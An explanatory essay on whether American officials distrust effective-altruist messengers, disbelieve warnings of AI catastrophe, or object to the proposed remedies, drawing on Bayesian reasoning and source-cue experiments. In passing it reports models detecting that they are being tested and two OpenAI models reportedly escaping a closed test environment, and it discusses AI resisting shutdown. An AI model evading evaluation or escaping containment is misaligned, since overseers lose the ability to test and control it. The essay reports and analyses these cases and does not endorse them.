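# Did officials reject warnings of AI catastrophe, or the effective altruists who gave them?

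## The warnings, the people who gave them and the officials who heard them

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have told governments that advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control (the catastrophic-risk claim). Many of the people who first brought this claim to officials had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Between 2023 and 2026 a growing number of officials, especially in the United States, turned against both the warnings and the movement. It is hard to tell whether they disbelieved the claim, distrusted the people making it or disliked the policies that came with it, because they usually encountered the claim, the people and the policies together.

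### Loss of control and misuse

Warnings of AI catastrophe take two main forms. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people cannot stop. Misuse means people using AI to do great harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Someone can believe either warning without the other. A biologist might worry about a chatbot that coaches a novice through making a pathogen, but have no view on machines that resist shutdown.

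The evidence is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the first international AI summit, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. Several developers had added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

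That assessment covered only evidence from before December 2025. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had described AI behaviour that undermines human control, such as a model detecting that it is being tested, as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper from October, rated loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and recommended that regulators analyse them separately from misuse.

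Some governments already differ on which AI risks their institutes cover. According to the same paper, South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So an American official who funds testing of AI models for bioweapons risks but dismisses the idea of an AI takeover is not necessarily inconsistent, because that official accepts the part of the claim about weapons and rejects the part about loss of control.

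### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known warning of AI catastrophe is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

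The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the statement's signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head companies building AI, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

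Several of the statement's signatories, including Hinton, had made their names decades before effective altruism existed, so nobody can sensibly treat the signatories as a list of effective altruists. The one-sentence statement also proposes no specific policy, such as licensing, mandatory testing or a slowdown, so an official could agree with it without committing to any legislation.

### How part of effective altruism came to AI

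*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Adherents look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which led many of them first to global health. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, puts the cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500.

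The same arithmetic can favor work on AI risk. A one-in-a-million cut in the chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people alive saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting the generations who would never be born. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, count those generations too, which makes the total far larger than anything bednets can offer. The weak point is the probability, which nobody can measure the way they can measure deaths from malaria.

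The movement took this step slowly, and some members took it before others. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces how Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, changed his mind. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group warning about unfriendly AI, partly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed its mission. He had reversed his position by 2015, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute persuaded him that no mainstream academic field had the relevant expertise, and so there was no established authority to defer to.

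That may well have been right about 2015. It also meant that a funder from outside computer science was choosing who would count as an expert, and many early advocates were self-taught. Some effective altruists were uneasy about the direction. The philosopher Peter Singer had reservations about putting extinction risk ahead of poverty, and a researcher whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed hoped the cause was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

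The movement had political weaknesses as well. Its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, about 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, which would not help them with a Republican administration, whatever they believed about AI.

### Open Philanthropy's money

Most of the EA-linked money in AI safety has come through Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It published its first brief report on AI risk in 2015 and started making grants around then. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient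 Giving (2025).

The AI share has grown steeply. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026, with $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, recruiting and training people), so they don't measure lobbying.

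The largest sums the funder names go to research groups. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, receives $160 million. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, receives more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, receives $68 million over three. Training programmes cost far less and may matter as much. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research fellowship. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites MATS's own figure that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and adds that they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

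Some of the money funds work closer to government. Coefficient Giving has invited proposals for policy reports and legal analysis. *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), an entry in the third-party database Longterm Wiki, records a $10 million grant in September 2025 to RAND, a think tank with long-standing ties to the American military. Open Philanthropy also backed the Horizon fellowships, which later became controversial because they place technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

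### Who the messengers are

Below, "messenger" means any person or organisation that warns officials that AI could cause a catastrophe. Messengers are EA-linked if they have funding or staff ties to effective altruism (EA) or describe themselves as part of the movement. Being called EA by an opponent does not count.

| Messengers | Examples | Kind of tie to effective altruism | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
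| EA-linked organisations | Redwood Research, Epoch AI, MATS | Open Philanthropy funding; in some cases staff or self-description too | Strong |
| Eminent scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Grants to some scientists' institutes and projects; joint statements | Weak to moderate, depending on the person |
| National-security figures | Former officials, defence analysts | Careers made elsewhere; some think tanks take Open Philanthropy grants | Weak for most individuals, moderate for some institutions |
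| Company heads | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Past funding of OpenAI; early staff and funders of Anthropic; adherents on safety teams | Strong in Anthropic's early years, weaker elsewhere |
| Conservatives | Republican legislators, populist commentators | Any tie likely to run through a shared campaign or funder | Probably weak as a group |
| Religious leaders | Clergy, church advisers on technology | Any tie likely to run through a shared campaign or funder | Probably weak as a group |

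The last two rows are based on an inference. Effective altruists are mostly left of centre and, as Taillandier and colleagues report, predominantly non-religious, so a senator from the populist right or a bishop is unlikely to be one. Either could still have received a briefing or a grant from an EA-linked group, and only checking each case would show whether they had.

The other rows are unclear for better reasons. The movement counts many people as its own. *Effective altruism in depth* lists among its achievements the alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, helped to found. A critic can quote the movement's own website to argue that effective altruism is behind all of AI safety.

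Self-description, by contrast, undercounts effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It attributes this partly to a wish for political alliances that a niche ideology would hinder. Anthropic is also hard to classify. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that *Time* found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, but notes that neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

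Funding is easier to check but can be just as misleading. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but that does not make Altman an effective altruist. In 2026, twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The grant connects Tsimerman to the funder, but it is poor evidence of what he thinks about charity or future generations. AI safety work also no longer depends on a single donor. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one forum author's count of the field's funding, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

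Ideas can spread without money or membership. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its members then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations. If that is right, an official may hear an argument that came from EA from someone who has never been to an EA meeting. That would not make the argument wrong or mean that the speaker is hiding anything.

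### From Bletchley to the attacks of 2026

Officials were receptive at first. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Days later, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments including those of the United States and China issued a declaration that named misuse and "issues of control" among the risks, according to the international report by Bengio and colleagues. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill. President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit. That June the administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute, and in September Newsom signed a second,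 lighter safety bill. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Company heads also called for a slower pace in September. The administration responded by attacking effective altruism by name, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

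### The question

Those September replies contained at least two objections, one to a movement and one to a factual claim. The administration also argued that slowing down would give China the lead. This third objection is to the remedy, and someone who fully believed the extinction statement could still make it.

How advocates should respond depends on whether officials object to the messenger, the claim or the remedy. If officials discount the warnings because of who delivers them, a retired general or a bishop with the same argument ought to persuade more of them than an EA-linked think tank, and advocates should look for such people. If officials do not believe the claim, changing the speaker will do little, and better evidence might do more. If they object to the remedy, even an official who trusts the messenger and accepts the danger will refuse it, but might accept a less burdensome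 policy from the same people. The objections can also reinforce one another, because an official who dislikes a policy has a motive to think badly of its sponsors.

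## How to tell distrust of a source from disbelief in a claim

An official may object to the messenger, the claim or the policy proposed in response to the risk. An official may also oppose the claim for reasons of interest or party, and attack the messenger because the attack works. All four motives can lead to the same speech and the same vote. Telling them apart requires cases where the speaker, the claim or the policy changed while the other two stayed roughly the same.

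### Four explanations

Few officials can check claims about neural networks themselves, so most rely on source cues, which are information about the speaker used as a shortcut for judging the claim. An official who looks into the EA-linked groups finds that many share one large funder, and may suppose that their staff joined because they already thought AI was dangerous. Such people would probably issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the official learns little from their warnings, even if they are all sincere.

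Another official might have listened to the whole argument and found it weak, perhaps because much of the case that people could lose control of AI depends on how future systems would behave. Hearing the same argument from a general would not change this official's mind.

An official who accepts the danger can still object to the remedy, and not only because of competition with China. They might think that licensing would protect large companies from small ones, or that the dangerous work would continue despite it. An official who expects the policy to fail could reasonably vote no at almost any level of belief in the danger, because they don't think the policy would reduce it.

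The last explanation does not assume that officials are acting on their beliefs about AI. A legislator may depend on technology donors, or belong to a party whose leader has already taken a side. Attacking the group then has advantages over arguing about AI, because it requires no technical knowledge and also discredits anything the group might say later.

If one of these explanations is mostly right, changing one element at a time should have roughly these results:

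| Officials mainly... | New messenger, same claim and remedy | New claim, same messenger and remedy | New remedy, same messenger and claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| distrust the messenger | Belief and support rise if they trust the newcomer | Little change, because they discount the new claim too | Little change in belief; a lighter policy still suffers from its sponsor |
| disbelieve the claim | Little change | Belief rises if the new claim has better evidence | Little change in belief; they support only policies they would want anyway |
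| object to the remedy | Little change in support, even if belief rises | Little change in support while the same policy follows | Support rises; stated belief may rise as well |
| oppose it for interest or party | Attacks move to the new messenger | Attacks continue while the claim threatens the same interest | Attacks fade if the new policy spares that interest |

In real cases, the messenger, the claim and the remedy usually change together. A retired general who warns about AI, for example, will probably talk more about weapons than machine takeover, and ask more for testing than for a pause. The bottom two rows are also hard to tell apart, because both kinds of official respond to a change of policy. But an official who objects to the cost of a remedy should welcome any cheaper version, whereas one who is protecting an interest will care about who pays.

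### How much a warning should change a belief

Inaction is poor evidence of distrust, because an official can trust a source and still doubt its warning. Suppose an official puts the chance that the risk is real at 10%, and a trusted source warns 80% of the time if the risk is real and 20% of the time if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the risk is real in 100, and the source warns in 80 of those. It also warns in 180 of the other 900. So 80 of the 260 warnings are correct, and hearing one should raise the official's estimate from 10% to about 31%.

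A distrusted source warns 95% of the time if the risk is real and 90% of the time if it is not. In the same 1,000 situations, it gives 95 correct warnings and 810 false ones. A warning from this source should therefore raise the official's belief only from 10% to about 10.5%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (chance of a warning if the risk is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

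The ratio in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the warning supports the claim of danger. It is 4 for the trusted source and about 1.06 for the distrusted one. The distrusted source's warning is weak evidence because the source is nearly as likely to warn in a safe world as in a dangerous one, which can be true even if it isn't lying or wrong about anything.

Suppose next that the official will support a policy only if they put the risk above 40%. Neither warning raises their estimate that high (it would take a ratio of more than 6), so they do nothing either way. An observer who sees only the inaction can't tell whether the official trusted the source, and can't rule out plain disbelief in the claim either. An official who started at 1% and fully trusted the first source would end up at about 4%, and would also do nothing.

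The first three explanations correspond to different parts of the calculation. An official who distrusts the messenger gives the warning a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes their estimate of the risk. One who disbelieves the claim starts with a low estimate, and one who objects to the remedy needs a high estimate before acting. An official who opposes the claim out of self-interest or party loyalty may not be making the calculation at all.

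The threshold depends on the policy. If a remedy costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *B*, it is worth adopting when the chance of the harm exceeds *C/B*, so a threshold of 40% means that the remedy costs two-fifths of what it would save. The same official, offered a cheaper policy with a threshold of 20%, would act after the trusted warning but still not after the distrusted one. With a threshold of 5%, the official would act in both cases, and would have done so before any warning. This complicates the last column of the table. When a light bill succeeds after a heavy one fails, as with the two AI safety bills that reached California's governor, cost may have mattered, but the official need not have believed much in the danger.

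### When a second messenger adds little

A second warning might persuade an official when one trusted warning is not enough. Suppose a second source is as reliable as the first and reached its view independently. Of the 1,000 situations, both sources warn in 100, and the risk is real in 64 of those. The official's belief should therefore rise to 64%, well past the threshold.

But if the second source merely repeats what it read in the first one's paper, its warning would have followed the first whether or not the risk was real, so belief stays at 31%. Most real sources fall somewhere between independence and repetition. If the second source, having seen the first warning, joins in 95% of the time when the risk is real and 85% of the time when it is not, belief rises only to about 33%.

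The length of a list of signatures can be a poor measure of the evidence behind a claim. More than 350 people signed the 2023 extinction statement, but together they supplied somewhere between one and 350 separate pieces of evidence, since many of them knew the same arguments and some worked for the same companies. A signatory who heard the argument second-hand still adds real information if they checked it and would have refused to sign had it failed. It is hard for an official to know from outside whether a signatory would have refused.

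It also makes the first column of the table harder to interpret. If a bishop repeats a briefing from an EA-linked group and an official remains unmoved, the official may disbelieve the claim, or may have noticed where the briefing came from and distrusted the source. Changing the messenger is a good test only when the new messenger has thought about the claim independently.

### Experiments on source cues

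Some people give a source a lot of weight when it is their own party. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. For some students, the plan was more generous than any that existed, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, and for others it was harsher than any that existed, with $250 a month. Cohen also varied the plan's reported support, which was either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

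On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when they did not. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they did not. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. The students did understand the difference, because in a second study, liberals who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31. They also weren't skimming, since in a third study, conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who did not and remembered about as many details.

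The students also misjudged their own reasons. They rated the details of the plan as a major influence on their opinion (5.71 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as a minor one (3.25). If officials are similar, an official could sincerely say "I looked at the evidence" and be wrong about what decided their opinion.

Cohen's experiments are limited evidence here because the samples were small and the students were judging whether to support a policy, which is closer to accepting a remedy than to believing a factual claim about danger. The first study had 72 students left after exclusions.

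Later research suggests that party cues weaken when people know more about a policy. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* (Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue, 2023) describes a 2011 experiment by John Bullock that randomly varied party cues and the amount of policy information. The more information people had, the less the cues influenced them. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a newer study also found that clear policy information reduced party influence, but urging people to think harder had no measurable effect. The cues may also be weaker outside the laboratory. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Rasmus Skytte, reports that party cues in ordinary news coverage barely changed most people's policy views.

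Officials differ from ordinary voters, however, because judging how much a label tells them is part of their job. Bergan and colleagues asked state legislators and members of the public to judge how members of Congress had voted, using profiles that gave each member's party and some irrelevant facts. The legislators were much more accurate and more inclined to give the irrelevant facts less weight.

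The experiment closest to the position of an AI safety group took place among civil servants in British Columbia, and the researcher who ran it describes it in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* Policy analysts rated the credibility of excerpts from real research on the minimum wage and on tax. For half of the analysts, the researcher randomly switched the authors' names and left the text alone. Attributing an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, to University of Toronto academics raised the odds of a higher credibility rating by nearly 300%. Attributing an excerpt by Toronto economists to a left-wing think tank lowered the odds by 68%. If the chance of a higher rating had been 50%, the first change would raise it to about 80% and the second would lower it to about 24%.

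These are large effects, but on paper ratings, which an analyst risks nothing by giving. *Limits of Lobbying* measured legislators' public positions. In four field experiments in two state legislatures, it found no evidence that policy expertise from three lobbyists influenced legislators. The same expertise did influence them when it came from a legislative staffer. This is about the best evidence there is for the first explanation, because the legislators could evidently use the information and were cautious about who brought it. But trust may not explain the whole difference, because legislators also see more of their staff and may pay more attention to them.

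An endorser's party also affects officials' interest, though less than in Cohen's studies. Pereira (2021), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, worked with an advocacy group that emailed 18,741 local elected officials about a real immigrant inclusion programme. Each email quoted a Republican, a Democrat or both from Salt Lake County, where both parties had supported the programme. Of the officials, 38.3% clicked on a link, but they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click when the endorsement came from the other party than when it came from their own.

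A joint endorsement by both parties did no better than one from the opposing party alone. This is hard to explain if officials use party only as a clue to whether a policy will suit them, since support from both sides ought to reassure them. Pereira thinks favouritism towards one's own group fits the results better, although he did not design the experiment to settle the point. The result also gives reason to doubt that a bipartisan group of messengers will automatically do better than a partisan one.

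Congressional staff seem to respond to both the speaker and the argument. In *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, LaPira (2011) showed them issues advocated by more or less credible coalitions, with arguments based on either evidence or values. Staff gave priority to the issues that credible coalitions advocated. Evidence also helped, but only among staff who decided in a "noncompensatory" way, meaning that strength on one point could not make up for weakness on another. In his dissertation, *Is it who says it, or what they say?*, LaPira proposed that lawmakers who don't specialise in a subject rely more on who is speaking. If so, the source of a warning should matter a good deal for AI, which few legislators know well.

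Officials can, however, accept unwelcome facts, at least in a survey. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented local and state policymakers across the United States with established expert findings on three policy debates, and they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. But experts have no comparable agreement on the chance of an AI catastrophe. None of these experiments was about AI risk. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers emailed state legislative offices about AI policy, but they varied the message and kept the sender the same.

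### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

What we should do about a problem has no bearing on whether it exists, but people often reason as if it did, a habit called solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested it in *Solution Aversion* with four studies, mostly on Republicans and climate change. Campbell said that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expected when the proposed answer was taxation or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

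The habit isn't confined to the right. In the fourth study, on crime, supporters of gun control were more sceptical of a problem when they disliked the solution.

Some officials who seem not to believe in AI catastrophe may actually be objecting to licensing or a slowdown. An official who dismisses the risk as a hoax when someone proposes a pause might have been more open to the same claim if it had come with a proposal for government-funded research. Researchers could test this by pairing the same warning with different policies and seeing whether officials' stated beliefs change.

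The test would not be perfect, because people sometimes use surveys to cheer for their side, as Pereira points out, and a politician has even more reason to do so in public. Some of the Republicans in the climate study may have meant "I'm against carbon taxes" and had no settled view on temperatures. A remedy can also affect belief for a sensible reason. If a group calls for more regulation whatever the problem is, its claim to have found another problem that needs regulation is weak evidence that the problem exists. An official who doubts the claim for this reason distrusts the group, partly because of the remedy it proposes.

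### Attacking the messenger as a tactic

Discrediting an opponent can itself be a lobbying method. *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) presents a mathematical model of industry-backed groups that try to undermine a non-governmental organisation (NGO). Because the policymaker in the model faces a fixed cost of acting, industry can create doubt in two ways. It can suggest that the NGO might be a radical whose warnings nobody should rely on, or it can set up a think tank, which may itself be radical, to oppose the NGO.

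This could work on the official in the earlier example, who puts the risk at 64% after hearing two independent, trusted warnings. Without saying anything about AI, an opponent could persuade the official that one of the sources would have warned almost regardless of the facts, 95% of the time if the risk were real and 90% if it weren't. The official's estimate would then fall to about 32%, below the 40% threshold, and the policy would fail.

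Accusations about money seem to work on voters. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three survey experiments that people followed their party's position much less when they learned that the party had taken it because of lobbying by interest groups and donors. Critics who describe AI safety as one billionaire's project make a similar appeal.

An attack can be both tactical and accurate, so pointing out the motive doesn't refute it. A tactical attack can also create real distrust. A party leader may attack effective altruists to help an ally in industry, and a colleague with no stake in the matter may sincerely conclude that they can't be trusted. Showing that an attack is tactical requires evidence of inconsistency. An official who objects to philanthropic money in AI policy but welcomes industry money, or who finds a new fault in each new messenger, probably isn't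 very worried about sources.

### Fair discounting and the genetic fallacy

Officials can reasonably discount what an interested source says, but concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The official who heard the distrusted source and stayed at about 10.5% was being fair, given that view of the source. An official who drops from 10% to 2% on learning that effective altruists are worried has made the mistake. A warning should lower belief only if the source warns more often when there is no danger than when there is, and few critics would say that even of the groups they most dislike. If anything, silence from such a group should be reassuring, since on the same numbers it would cut the official's belief from 10% to about 5%.

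The official's estimate of the source can be wrong. Someone is guessing if they assume, without having read an AI safety group's work, that the group would issue a warning regardless of the evidence.

The discount should also apply only to what the official has to take on trust. Suppose a group reports that a model behaved differently when it detected a test. If other laboratories can rerun the experiment, the official can wait for their results and disregard who ran it first. If the same group puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, there is no experiment to rerun, and the official has to judge the estimate in large part by the group's record and incentives. The catastrophic-risk claim contains both sorts of statement, so distrust of the group can justify discounting its estimates but not ignoring findings that others can check.

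People on both sides also have financial interests. An AI safety charity may raise more money when people are frightened, while an investor in AI companies may lose money and so has a reason to call the risk imaginary. Heads of AI companies have mixed interests, since regulation could hurt them but talk of enormously powerful AI may help them sell it. An official who discounts the charity's warnings because of its interest should discount the investor's reassurances for the same reason.

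By the same reasoning, people who speak against their apparent interest deserve more weight, and an unplanned result in Cohen's study may reflect this. When Republicans supported the plans, students of both political persuasions rated the generous welfare plan above the harsh one, 4.94 to 3.70. When Democrats supported them, students leaned towards the harsh plan, 4.59 to 3.88, although that difference was only marginally significant. Cohen suggests that the students may have trusted politicians who went against their expected bias, preferred moderates, or thought harder about a surprising position.

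## What officials say they reject

Officials' statements are the most direct evidence of what they object to, though officials choose their words with an audience in mind. A statement can target the messenger (including the messenger's other beliefs and funders), the claim, the proposed remedy, or the motive, meaning what the messenger would gain if others believed the warning. Messenger and motive overlap, but the distinction is useful because American officials tend to attack effective altruists for their beliefs and AI companies for their interests.

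### Vance, Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 was mostly about regulation as a remedy for AI risk. He told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to Nover (2025) in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry as a rebuke to European policy. In his best-known line, published in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Here he mocks people who worry about safety but doesn't deny that there are dangers. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him conceding that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

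Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, recalls that on the same visit Vance compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette and called both "dangerous in the wrong hands". So he accepted some version of the risk of misuse. But a sword does nothing by itself, so the comparison excludes the risk of losing control of AI.

Vance's emphasis had changed by September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within days several company heads had called for a slowdown. Vance told reporters that every technology carries risks but that Americans shouldn't "be scared of anything". He found it odd that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Sunil also reports that he said the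 administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently. Vance played down the claim that AI could kill everyone, and his harshest words were about the companies' motives.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, had attacked the movement itself ten months earlier, in November 2025. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had made Americans distrust AI by spending $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

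The $1 billion figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, followed by Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. In December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023*, she estimated the total at half a billion dollars since 2014, excluding money for nearer-term concerns such as privacy, disinformation and the labour market.

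Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, and nobody in the movement seriously disputes it. But her total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, and a grant to a technical laboratory funds very little propaganda. Her map also doesn't show that the groups act together. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune three years before Sacks named him as a paymaster.

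The poll is weaker evidence still. China and the United States differ in their press, their politics and their recent experience of economic growth, and any of these could explain a gap in attitudes to AI. To show that donors caused it, Sacks would have needed something like a fall in American trust that followed the spending. Adelstein pointed out that in 2025 most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are roughly the subjects that Weiss-Blatt's first count excluded. (That reply has aged. In September 2026 Forlini cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.)

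Even if Sacks were entirely right, he would have explained the public's fear without showing whether it is justified. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint about money.

Sacks kept making the charge after he left the post. By April 2026 he had launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Coxon's warning spread in September, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the reaction was a "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the elections and the rise of open-source AI. He may well have been sincere. But he set up a political fund for AI after objecting to rich donors shaping opinion about it, so he doesn't seem to object to rich donors as such.

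### Trump's "hoax" and the campaign against effective altruism

On 14 September 2026 Trump attacked the warnings in a series of posts on Truth Social. He called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and asked why the leaders of an industry would ever call for regulation that would bankrupt them (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The same day he told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster"*).

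The remark about robots is a very plain denial of loss of control. The word "hoax" is less informative, because Trump seems to use it for most things that hurt him politically. Basu notes that he has also applied it to climate change, the Epstein files and the cost of living. He would probably have used it about AI whether or not he had looked at the evidence.

Trump didn't quite stick to the denial, either. He wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This argument against new laws assumes that there is something to guard against, though Trump may have been thinking of ordinary corporate misconduct. He also boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people"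 like Dario Amodei from doing bad things, and said that Amodei was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

The Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic that year, attacked the effective altruism movement. "Americanism, not effective altruism," it posted in mid-September. Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to strong-arm the military, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". None of these remarks addresses whether AI could escape human control. Hegseth's complaint seems to be about who decides how the armed forces use AI, and he could have made it about a company with no views on extinction.

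A memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried.

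None of this is an argument about AI, and some of it is a hostile description of views that effective altruists do hold. Many of them care about animals, foreigners and future generations, and a few have written about the welfare of shrimp. The memo wrongly put Amodei among the movement's founders, but Anthropic does have connections to the movement. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety.

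Curi and Caputo also report that Anthropic staff had asked months earlier whether Amodei could meet Trump, and that White House officials privately advised them to drop the idea. One senior official explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. This is some of the better evidence that officials distrusted the messenger, because they gave the advice in private, with no voters to impress. But the account is second-hand, and the official gave it to reporters while Trump's allies were attacking Amodei in public. It also concerns one man's manner and politics. Sources said the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians", which isn't an objection to charity or longtermism.

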